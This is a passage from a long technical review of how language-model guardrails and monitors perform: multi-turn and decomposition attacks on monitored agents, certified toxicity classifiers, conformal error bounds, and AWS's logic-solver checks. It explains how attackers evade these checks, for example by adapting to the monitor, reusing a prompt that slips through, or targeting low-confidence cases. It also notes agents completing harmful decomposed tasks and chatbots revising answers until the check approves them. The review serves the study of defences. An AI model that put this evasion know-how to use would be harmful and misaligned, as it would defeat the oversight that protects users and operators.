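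The 42.1% doesn't measure the monitor's effect either, because Pratap and colleagues did not run the multi-turn attacks without a monitor. Nobody can tell from the audit whether the monitor reduced the attacks' success, increased it or had no effect. Pratap and colleagues set the figure beside the 13.33% for undefended single prompts, but note that the two are not comparable.

The scoring method may also partly explain the low detection rate. A keyword scorer rated half of the conversations and a language model rated the other half, but the published figures combine the two. A keyword scorer will miss a politely worded request even if it would make a careful reader suspicious, and in such cases the premise might hold with a better scorer. Pratap and colleagues consider separate results for the two scorers the most important follow-up to this part of the audit.

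In October, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reported much better detection in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They tested monitors on 582 decomposition attacks on AI agents and 583 harmless tasks. Their sequential monitor was a language model that rated the conversation so far from 1 to 10 and flagged it above a threshold, without CUSUM. It caught 95.6% of the attacks while flagging at most 10% of the harmless tasks, but it was hardly better than chance on prompt injections. A version that judged only the agent's actions caught 94.3% of the decomposition attacks and 99.7% of the injections.

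Suspicion clearly rose in those decomposition attacks, but often at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the attacker's goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of attacks gave a well-timed flag in only 16.6% of them, and the best monitor on this measure did so in 49.5%. Almost all the badly timed flags were too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags stop attacks, but they may also interrupt people whose requests would have turned out harmless.

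Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. Most of the models they tried as action-judging monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. The audit's "clean" conversations were failed attacks of a similar kind, so its 15.1% is not unusually high.

Several differences between the studies could explain why one monitor caught 12% of attacks and the other 96%. Pramod and colleagues took their attacks from the benchmark on which the original monitor had scored 93%. These attacks typically had seven steps, compared with four in the audit. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the individual steps in that benchmark look more suspicious than the role-play prompts people share online. That is plausible, but the studies also used different scorers and stopping rules, and neither tested its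 monitor on the other's conversations. Neither study used attackers who adapted to the monitor. In *SoK*, attackers who adjusted their messages during the conversation succeeded more than 90% of the time against most guardrails.

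## Can a classifier be proved to catch a whole region of harmful prompts?

Erase-and-check can do no better than its filter, and developers can test a filter only on the prompts they have. Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that a filter catches every prompt in a region, including prompts that nobody has written yet. They defined the region inside the classifier because they could not define it in the text. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can ask for the same thing.

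### Checking the worst corner of a box

Their classifiers work in two stages. A language model first turns the text into a list of d numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A much simpler stage, called the head, then multiplies each coordinate xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant b (the bias), and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

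z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,  score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The proof covers only the head:

1. Run known harmful examples through the first stage and record the point each one produces.
2. Draw a box around the points, from the smallest value lᵢ to the largest value uᵢ in each dimension. Kezins and colleagues first rotate the axes to make the box fit more tightly, which leaves the scores unchanged.
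3. Calculate the lowest z anywhere in the box. Each coordinate contributes to z separately, so this is z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.
4. If the score for z_min is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

The result is exact because the score always rises with z. A box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, but we can use the formula to find the worst one without checking them all.

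Suppose there are two dimensions, the weights are (2, −1), the bias is −1 and the threshold is 0.5. Two known harmful prompts lie at (1, 0) and (3, 2), so these points are opposite corners of the box.

| Corner | z | Score | Known prompt there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| (3, 0) | 5 | 0.99 | No |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | No |

The formula gives min(2, 6) + min(0, −2) − 1 = −1, the value in the last row. The classifier catches both known prompts, but the box fails because of a corner where no known prompt lies.

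A tighter shape would avoid this, but it would add little to ordinary testing. Every point on the straight line between the two prompts has a z between 1 and 3. The smallest convex shape around a set of points contains only weighted averages of those points, and the z of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the points' z values. That shape therefore passes exactly when every known prompt passes, which a developer can check by running the classifier on them. So a box can fail either because the classifier misses a known prompt or because the box includes space outside the convex shape.

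### Results for three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three. They drew the boxes around 10,000 exchanges labelled harmful from *ToxiGen* (2022), a collection of machine-generated statements about social groups. For each classifier, they tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of points. They tried two thresholds. The "optimal" one balanced misses against false alarms on 200 test exchanges, and the "pessimistic" one was low enough to catch all 100 harmful exchanges among them. The two thresholds were the same for Llama.

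The boxes failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds, which Kezins and colleagues describe as proof of "safety holes". The holes in the large boxes could be found without the proof, because some of the 10,000 known examples scored below the lowest threshold of 0.13. The lowest scores were 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret, because the clustering method can leave outliers out of every cluster, and those outliers may include the lowest-scoring examples.

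A good classifier should sometimes fail this check. When Kezins and colleagues tested how well the boxes matched new examples, GPT-2's large box contained 83% of the harmful ones. Its reported precision of 56% implies that it also contained at least 44 of the 100 harmless ones. To pass the check on that box, a classifier would have to flag all of those harmless examples.

Llama's large box had the opposite problem, since it contained only 23% of the new harmful examples. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model spreading its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions may explain much of it. A new point is outside the box if it exceeds the old range in even one dimension. If it comes from the same source as the 9,900 points used for this test, the chance of that in any given dimension is 2/9,901. Llama's points have 4,096 dimensions, so if these were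 independent, the chance of landing inside the box would be

(1 − 2/9,901)⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 44%.

For the standard small GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the measured 83%. Using several smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a probabilistic version. They fitted one or more bell-shaped Gaussian distributions to the harmful points and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that lies above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage.

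| Classifier | Coverage, optimal threshold | Harmful test exchanges caught | Harmless ones flagged | Coverage, pessimistic threshold | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 100% | 59 of 100 |

Coverage is a share of a fitted curve, not of prompts, and it is a poor guide to which classifier is best. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the optimal threshold, although it made the most mistakes. BERT's 100% coverage at the pessimistic threshold is rounded, since at least one known harmful example scored below that threshold. At the same threshold, BERT also flags 59% of harmless exchanges.

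### Counterexamples that nobody can read

When a box fails, the formula gives the coordinates of a point that the classifier would miss, but not a prompt that produces that point. Kezins and colleagues call recovering such a prompt "fundamentally impossible" because the point is a compressed summary of the whole text.

That claim is too strong for real prompts in models like GPT-2 and Llama. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts to such models almost surely produce different final points. The final point therefore identifies the prompt in principle, although the paper's efficient recovery method needs the model's internal state at every position in the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses the states at every position, and identifies efficient computation as the difficulty.

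But a corner of a box may not correspond to any prompt. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length and infinitely many points in the box, so almost none of the points come from text. In the two-dimensional example, we can't tell from the formula whether any text would produce (1, 2) or a point near it. A failed box may therefore alarm a developer about a weakness that no attacker can exploit.

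A box that passes can be just as misleading, because it may contain very few new sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied classifiers that recognise medical queries or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They could not verify any large box for either task. When they instead drew a tiny box around each known sentence, they verified 98% of the boxes for medical queries and 89% for robot questions, but those boxes contained only 0.09% and 1.95% of new variations on the same sentences. They warn that choosing boxes by how many pass gives "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless results".

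Drawing each box around a sentence and several rewritten versions of it gave a better compromise. For medical queries, verification succeeded for 62% of these boxes, compared with 38% of plain cubes, even though the cubes were smaller. The method helps only as far as the rewritten versions keep the original meaning. One program rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as a question about enjoying conversation.

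The distance a proof covers can also be far smaller than the distance between two words. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves properties of a small language model for every point within a certain distance of its normal inputs. Replacing a single token moved the input by at least 324 times that distance. The guarantee also covers a whole class of token sequences, but the space around each sequence contains no other wording.

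### Is the region what people mean by "harmful"?

Proofs about regions can be valuable when the task has an exact definition. Uddin and colleagues built a small network with a known skill and edited it to remove that skill. The skill appeared to be gone on all 40,401 inputs in a test grid, but a solver found an input on which it survived. They could be sure this was an error because they had defined the skill by a formula. They note that real harms may have no such definition, in which case their guarantee does not carry over.

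Kezins and colleagues use their 10,000 examples to define "harmful". Their proof therefore depends on the premise that the region around these examples is what "harmful" means, which nobody can verify. They acknowledge that the region gives no assurance about kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

Even for toxicity, the labels are uncertain. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled several collections of toxic text, found the labels in *ToxiGen* "particularly noisy" because each generated text had received the label of its prompt. One of the low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues present as a failure combines a list of sexist remarks with an innocuous reply about news articles. Whether the classifier was wrong depends on whether it should judge the remarks or the reply.

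Even with better labels, nearby points might not have similar meanings. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used for training, but between 0% and 43% accurate on two other collections of harmful prompts. The researchers then kept the phrasing of harmful prompts but made their content innocent, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts, apparently because they had learned how harmful requests tend to be worded.

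This is only indirect evidence about the boxes, because Wang and colleagues left the language models unchanged, while Kezins and colleagues trained theirs for the task. Their Llama classifier also performed well on ToxiGen after training on a different collection. But they tested the boxes only on examples from the collection they had used to define them, so the boxes could still have the same weakness.

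### Stability and correctness

A robustness certificate avoids the problem of defining harm because it guarantees only that small changes to an input will not change the classifier's answer. Cullen and colleagues argue that this guarantee does not imply security, since it can also apply to a wrong answer, including one that an attacker has already caused.

In their example of a classifier that gives every input the same answer, that answer has probability 0.75. Randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and counts the answers, certifies a radius of

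r = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where s is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, p₁ is 0.75 and p₂ is 0.25, so r is about 0.67s for every prompt, harmful or harmless.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification as a minimal requirement. They argue that a change too small for people to notice should not alter a classifier's answer, and that a classifier that fails this test is unsafe for security-critical work, even though passing is not enough to make it safe. They also use verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, scores only 50% on this measure when half the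 test inputs are harmful and half are harmless.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the same kind of measure to penalise classifiers that always predict the most common class. This works well only if the test set is reasonably balanced. If 95% of the test prompts are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless scores 95%, so developers should report the score separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

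Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker who stays within the certified distance can push expected accuracy below verified robust accuracy. The theorem assumes that the correct answer stays the same within that distance. This is reasonable for invisible changes to an image, but less so for text, where inserting "not" can reverse a request. An attacker can also rewrite the whole prompt, which moves it far beyond any small distance. Mangal and colleagues concede that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. Using a second model to judge similarity would not solve the problem, since an attacker could fool both models at once.

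Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security. Their worry that users will neglect other protections is plausible, but they support it with an argument rather than measurements. They also point out that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Both sides could therefore agree that a classifier must be stable to be used. A developer has good reason to reject one whose output changes when someone adds a space to a prompt.

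## What does a statistical error bound promise when users choose their inputs?

A developer who cannot define harm formally can still collect harmful prompts and count how many a guardrail misses. Conformal prediction turns that count into a bound on the chance that the guardrail will miss the next harmful prompt. The bound requires no assumptions about how the classifier works or what harmful prompts look like, but it does require the next harmful prompt to be exchangeable with the collected ones. Attackers can break this assumption because they choose their own prompts.

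### Setting the threshold

Suppose a guardrail gives each prompt a suspicion score and blocks every prompt that scores at or above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect 999 harmful prompts that played no part in training the classifier. These form the calibration set.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that the guardrail misses nine of the 999.

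If a new harmful prompt is exchangeable with these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail misses the prompt only if its score ranks among the ten lowest, which happens with probability 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only reduce this probability.

Conformal risk control extends the idea to other kinds of loss. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that raising t never reduces it. The developer picks the highest t for which

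(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next exchangeable case is then provably at most α. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on that case. In the example, nine misses plus one, divided by 1,000, again gives 1%. For agents that operate mobile apps, *CORA* (2026) uses this formula to keep the average share of harmful actions below a limit that the user sets.

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply the theorem to whole conversations. Their guardrail rescores the conversation after each turn and ends it if the score crosses a threshold. They calibrate it on jailbreak conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gave a harmful reply. If a new attack is exchangeable with these conversations, the guardrail stops it before the first harmful reply with at least the chosen probability. The turns within a conversation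 need not be exchangeable, so the guarantee can hold even when attackers change tactics from turn to turn.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of exchangeable attacks in which a developer hires red teams at random from a finite pool. Members of the public are not drawn at random from that pool, and someone the guardrail has blocked may try again with a different approach. When the researchers calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guarantee held "in most but not all cases".

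### What the 1% averages over

The 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over prompts. A developer has only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain unusually obvious attacks, the threshold will be too high. If all the prompts are independent draws from one source, the true miss rate in the example lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and exceeds 1% for nearly half of them.

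*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this with a stronger guarantee, where the bound holds for all but a small share of calibration sets. In the example, using the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest would give at least 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 1%, but would also block more harmless prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) adapts the stronger guarantee to guardrails that answer only yes or no. These guardrails produce no score to compare with a threshold, so the developer tries many versions of the judge's instructions and picks one with a certified miss rate.

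Neither guarantee gives much information about the risk from a persistent attacker. Over 100 independently drawn prompts, a 1% miss rate again means a chance of about 63% that at least one gets through. An attacker who knows a prompt that gets through can also keep using it, and if the classifier always gives the same text the same score, the miss rate for that attacker is 100%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a prompt the attacker picked for getting through is not exchangeable with the calibration prompts.

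### Guarantees for each topic, user or attack

A low average can also hide a group of cases in which the guardrail fails badly. If 2% of harmful prompts concern one topic, the guardrail could miss half of those, catch everything else, and still have an average miss rate of 1%. In general, if the average error rate is bounded by α, a group that makes up a share p of all cases can have an error rate as high as α/p.

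A guardrail can stay within its average error limit and still miss the more harmful attacks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with tool calls, the structured commands through which agents act. An attacker usually does more damage by changing the recipient of a payment than by changing the wording of an email, but recipients and other targets made up only about 12% of the fields in the paper's data. In one test, the average violation rate was limited to 10%. The measured average was 2.9%, yet the guardrail let through every target field that attackers had altered.

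Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field, using only examples of that type. But even with no misses among n examples, the left side of the conformal formula is 1/(n + 1), so certifying a 1% limit for a group takes at least 99 examples from it. For fields that hold passwords and other credentials, Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples, which could support a limit of 4.3% at best, so they pooled the rarest types. A new user or a new attack is a group with no examples, so the lowest limit the formula can certify for it is 100%.

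Without assumptions about the data, a guardrail can guarantee a 1% miss rate for every individual harmful prompt only by blocking nearly everything. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Barber and colleagues that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without such assumptions. For any prompt outside the calibration set, the calibration data are consistent with the prompt being harmful and with it being harmless, so the guardrail cannot distinguish the two cases. To meet the guarantee if the prompt is harmful, it must block the prompt at least 99% of the time, so it blocks the prompt just as often if it is harmless. A developer can avoid this by assuming, for example, that prompts with similar meanings are equally harmful, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

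The experiment by Hu and Su shows how an attacker can exploit the difference between the average and the individual case. They used conformal prediction to produce sets of plausible answers from four open models answering multiple-choice questions. When the models answered alone, the sets contained the correct answer 90% of the time. They then showed the models fabricated messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and this rate fell to 74%. The questions were the same, but the models had become less confident in the correct answers.

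An attacker can also choose which questions to target. Hu and Su pooled the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it seemed least confident. Coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator who monitored the average might not have noticed. These were exam-style questions, not harmful requests, and the effect varied a lot between models. When each model had its own threshold, Gemma kept its 90% coverage under pressure while Qwen's fell to 61%.

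### Guarantees kept by refusing to act

A conformal guarantee, like the certificate for erase-and-check, means little without the false alarm rate, because a guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests with the threshold set so that their guardrail ended 5% of harmless conversations. An automated attacker succeeded in 3.4% of its attacks, while prompts written by human red-teamers succeeded 47.2% of the time. In both tests, the researchers had instructed the target model to put compliance ahead of safety. To keep the success rate of the human attacks to 1%, a developer would have had to end many more harmless conversations.

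Hu and Su found a similar case, in which a different rule for building the answer sets seemed to withstand the attack only because its sets nearly always contained all four options.

If a system may withhold answers, there is a formula for how many it must withhold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a model that is wrong on a share μ of inputs and an operator who wants no more than a share α of the released answers to be wrong. If the system releases a share p, the released answers contribute at most αp to the total error and the withheld ones at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to

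share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With an error rate of 24% and a limit of 10%, the system must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. It can reach this minimum only if its confidence score picks out the wrong answers perfectly.

Error limits often can't be certified with real confidence scores. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of them, and 72 of those were among the 88 combinations whose errors varied least. None of the 80 exceeded its limit on the test data, so the certificates were reliable, but they were unavailable for most of the tasks at strict limits.

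*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a system that releases no answers at first, then begins to release a model's more confident answers once results from the current deployment provide enough evidence that the error rate will stay within the limit. The guarantee applies at every moment of that deployment, with an allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

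The tests covered 16 settings with medical and mathematical questions, and each setting was run ten times. In 13 of them, the questions were ordered so that the error rate changed over time, for example with easy questions before hard ones. In the other three, the order was random.

| Method | Settings in which it broke the limit | Settings in which it released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
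| Fixed threshold from conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Reweighting | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Online adaptation (two methods) | 14 and 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Releasing every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Khosravi and Huo write that their method combines validity with "non-refusing deployment on every cell", but in nine of these settings it released no answers, so it could not have broken the limit. In the other seven it released answers and stayed within the limit, compared with three for the fixed threshold. Refusing may sometimes have been right, since the model got 31.5% of the medical questions wrong and the strictest limit was 5%. Still, "no violations in 16 settings" would mislead a buyer who didn't know about the nine refusals.

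### What can replace exchangeability?

Statisticians have developed several methods for data that change after calibration. Each replaces exchangeability with a different assumption, and some also give a weaker guarantee.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The original average, for the new mix of inputs | The developer knows how the mix has changed, and each kind of input behaves as before |
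| Online adaptation | A long-run average close to the target | Correct labels arrive after decisions, and a run of early failures is acceptable |
| Shift detection | Few false alarms, and a likely warning if new inputs look different enough | Inputs arrive in long stretches, each from a single source |
| Anytime-valid test | Few false alarms, however long it runs | A correct label arrives after each decision |

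**Reweighting** makes some calibration examples count more than others. If attacks that involve code have doubled as a share of all attacks, each example of such an attack counts double. Reweighting doesn't help with an entirely new kind of attack, because there are no examples of it to reweight. It also made no difference in the experiment by Hu and Su, because the mix of questions was the same as before.

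The weights can also be hard to estimate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that estimation failed without warning for three of four safety classifiers. The estimator separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. Simplifying the data first raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this for only one kind of shift.

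**Online adaptation** makes the threshold stricter after errors and relaxes it when errors are rare. It can work well if change is gradual. In one of Kotte's tests, a fixed threshold exceeded the limit in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive one in only one. But when the data came from a different dataset, both exceeded it in 14 of 16 cases. Even when the guarantee holds, a long-run average of 1% allows 100 successful attacks in a row if the guardrail stops the next 9,900.

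**Shift detection** can warn the developer that the original guarantee may have lapsed, though it doesn't preserve that guarantee. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare a stream of attack prompts with each attack method they already know, and raise an alarm if none fits. They tested this on streams that switched to an unfamiliar method halfway through. Their two main detectors caught 46% and 65% of the switches, even with 500 prompts from the new method to examine. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method.

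New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Even so, adding either detector to an existing guardrail raised the share of successful attacks the system intercepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, assuming that a stricter review stops every prompt it receives. Leong reports a higher detection rate, 86.8%, but on an easier task, because most of the shifts were from harmless prompts to harmful ones. Leong's test measured whether the classifier's scores had changed, not whether it had become less accurate.

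**Anytime-valid tests** let an operator check for violations continuously without accumulating false alarms. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe such a test as a series of bets. Like the CUSUM monitor, it keeps a running score. Suppose that the limit on misses is 1%. The score starts at 1, and each harmful prompt multiplies it by 10.9 if the guardrail misses it and by 0.9 if the guardrail catches it. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

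0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, and an alarm at 20 is false no more than 5% of the time. Two misses at the start would take the score to about 119. The test works whatever kind of shift occurs, but it can only raise an alarm after some attacks have succeeded, and it doesn't guarantee that it will notice every violation.

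Conformal Selective Acting uses a similar bet in reverse, treating a threshold as unsafe until the score provides enough evidence that it is safe, so it starts by refusing. It also assumes that more confident answers are wrong less often and that any drift stays within a limit the operator declares.

Both methods depend on correct labels. Kotte proves that if a system learns the outcome only for the answers it releases, and the data can change in any way, it cannot both release answers and guarantee the error rate at all times. A monitor of this kind that also received labels for withheld answers kept within the limit in all 16 of the dataset changes where the other methods had failed. In those changes the models were wrong at least 40% of the time and the limit was 10%, so by the formula above the monitor had to withhold at least a third of the outputs. On other data, where the limit was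 achievable, Kotte reports that the monitor released 65% to 97% of outputs.

Exam questions have answer keys, so they are easy to label. The operator of a jailbreak guardrail would need to know whether each prompt was really harmful, and any fast, reliable way to find out could itself be used as the guardrail. Human reviewers could label a random sample instead. Khosravi and Huo prove that their guarantee still holds in this case, but when only 5% of cases are labeled, their bound on the expected wait for a certificate is 20 times as large.

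## What does a logic solver prove about a model's answer?

Like exam questions, some questions about policies have a definite right answer. An employer's handbook determines who may take parental leave, and an airline's conditions determine who gets a refund. If a computer can turn such a document into logical rules, it can prove that a chatbot's answer follows from those rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a guardrail based on this idea, called Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025.

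### From a handbook to a verdict

An example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, concerns an employee who asks about parental leave.

1. The employer uploads its handbook, and language models turn it into variables and rules. One rule is that anyone who works full-time and has been employed for more than 12 months is eligible for leave.
2. The employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that she is eligible. Several language models separately translate this exchange into premises (full-time = true, months = 18) and a claim (eligible = true).
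3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, tests the claim against the rules and premises.
4. The employer's application receives the result and decides whether to show the answer.

Only the third step involves a proof. If M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, the main results are:

- **Impossible:** P contradicts M.
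- **Invalid:** M and P together imply that C is false.
- **Valid:** M and P together imply C.
- **Satisfiable:** C may be true or false.

The solver proves a claim valid by showing that M, P and "not C" cannot all be true. The service checks for contradictions first, because every claim follows from contradictory premises.

The proof can be useful because rules often interact in ways that people and language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, who built the product, gives the example of a senior who has $35.40 to spend on a park ticket in the low season. With a 40% discount on the $37.50 fee, a $10 processing charge and 10% tax, the ticket costs $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents on the dollar. If she uses 15 of them, her discount falls to 25%,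 but the total is about $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable". Two older language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

The first two steps produce only estimates. AWS scores how faithfully the rules represent the document, and its confidence in a translation is the share of language models that agree on it. AWS acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors" and that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct. No one checks whether the premises are true either. If the employee has worked there for three months but writes 18, the claim is still valid.

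### The fake doctor's note

AWS warns that the service might accept a student's statement that he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. This could happen if no variable records whether the note is fake. AWS does not give the school's rules, so suppose the only one is that a student with a doctor's note may hand in work late. The statement is then translated into "has a note = true" and "may be late = true", and the second follows from the first by the rule.

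Adding the missing variable is not enough to fix this:

| The school's policy | Result for the fake note |
|---|---|
| A note permits lateness | Valid |
| The same rule, plus a variable for fake notes that no rule uses | Valid |
| The same rule, plus "a fake note does not permit lateness" | Impossible |
| Only "a genuine note permits lateness" | Satisfiable |
| "A genuine note permits lateness" and "a fake note does not" | Invalid |

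The second policy fails because the logic is monotonic, which means that an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. Once the rules and some of the premises imply that the student may be late, nothing else he writes can change that, so somebody has to rewrite the rule. Even the last policy catches only students who admit that their notes are fake.

AWS says the service would probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, and tells developers to treat such text as a warning. But the overall result is the worst finding on a ranking from "ambiguous translation" to "valid", and the ranking doesn't include untranslated text. A developer who reads only the overall result could therefore miss the warning.

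### The announcement and the documentation

In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations", which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The limits are in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*:

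- The service gives no protection from prompt injection. It checks whatever text it receives, so if an attacker has altered the premises, the proof is about the altered premises. AWS recommends a separate filter for this.
- It does not judge statements that fall outside the policy's variables, and it cannot tell whether an answer is off-topic.
- It returns findings without blocking anything. If the application ignores an "invalid" result, the user still sees the answer.

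AWS states these limits clearly in some places but not others. Its technical reference for the "valid" result, *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding*, describes the claims as "definitively true" with "no possible alternative interpretations", but the fake doctor's note is a counterexample.

### Where the 99% may come from

AWS did not publish a method of measurement with its announcement. Three months later, in November 2025, the first version of the product's paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported "soundness" above 99%. Neither version identifies this as the source of the announced figure, and soundness is not the same thing as accuracy at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues define it as

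soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved / all answers checked).

The guardrail was tested three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents. The language models wrote the rules, with no human corrections.

| | Guardrail's result: valid | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect or unsupported answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

Soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. But the guardrail approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, and it classified 42.4% of all answers correctly. A guardrail that approved everything would have classified 67% correctly. As with a conformal guarantee, a guardrail can do better on soundness by abstaining more often. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report the other figures alongside soundness.

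Of the 179 answers the guardrail called valid, 10 (5.6%) were incorrect, and this is the rate that matters to someone who has just received a "valid" result. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The guardrail approved 1.8% of the incorrect answers, so its soundness would be 99.8% for a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten and 98.2% for one that is always wrong.

The guardrail still let through fewer incorrect answers than a comparable system without a solver, in which three language models had to agree before approving an answer. The guardrail approved 10 incorrect answers and the three models approved 30, although the models also approved about twice as many correct ones. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they note that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

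They defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a referral to a human, and that a chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, if a chatbot keeps revising until the guardrail approves, the approved answer may still be wrong. After up to ten rounds on the test questions, a panel of language models put soundness at 89.9%. The panel rejects most correct answers, so the true figure was probably higher, but the 99.4% does not cover answers revised in this way.

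In a test on the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human corrections to the rules raised the share of correct answers recognised from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test included only 18 incorrect answers, so the true wrong-approval rate could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

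AWS repeated the 99% claim in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026), which offered "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". The solver does provide a mathematical guarantee, but only testing can measure the success rate of the whole service.

### Why a stronger solver does not repair the translation

A stronger solver could handle longer policies and harder arithmetic, which the present service sometimes fails on. It would not reduce wrong approvals that come from a bad rule or translation, because in those cases the solver already reasons correctly from faulty input.

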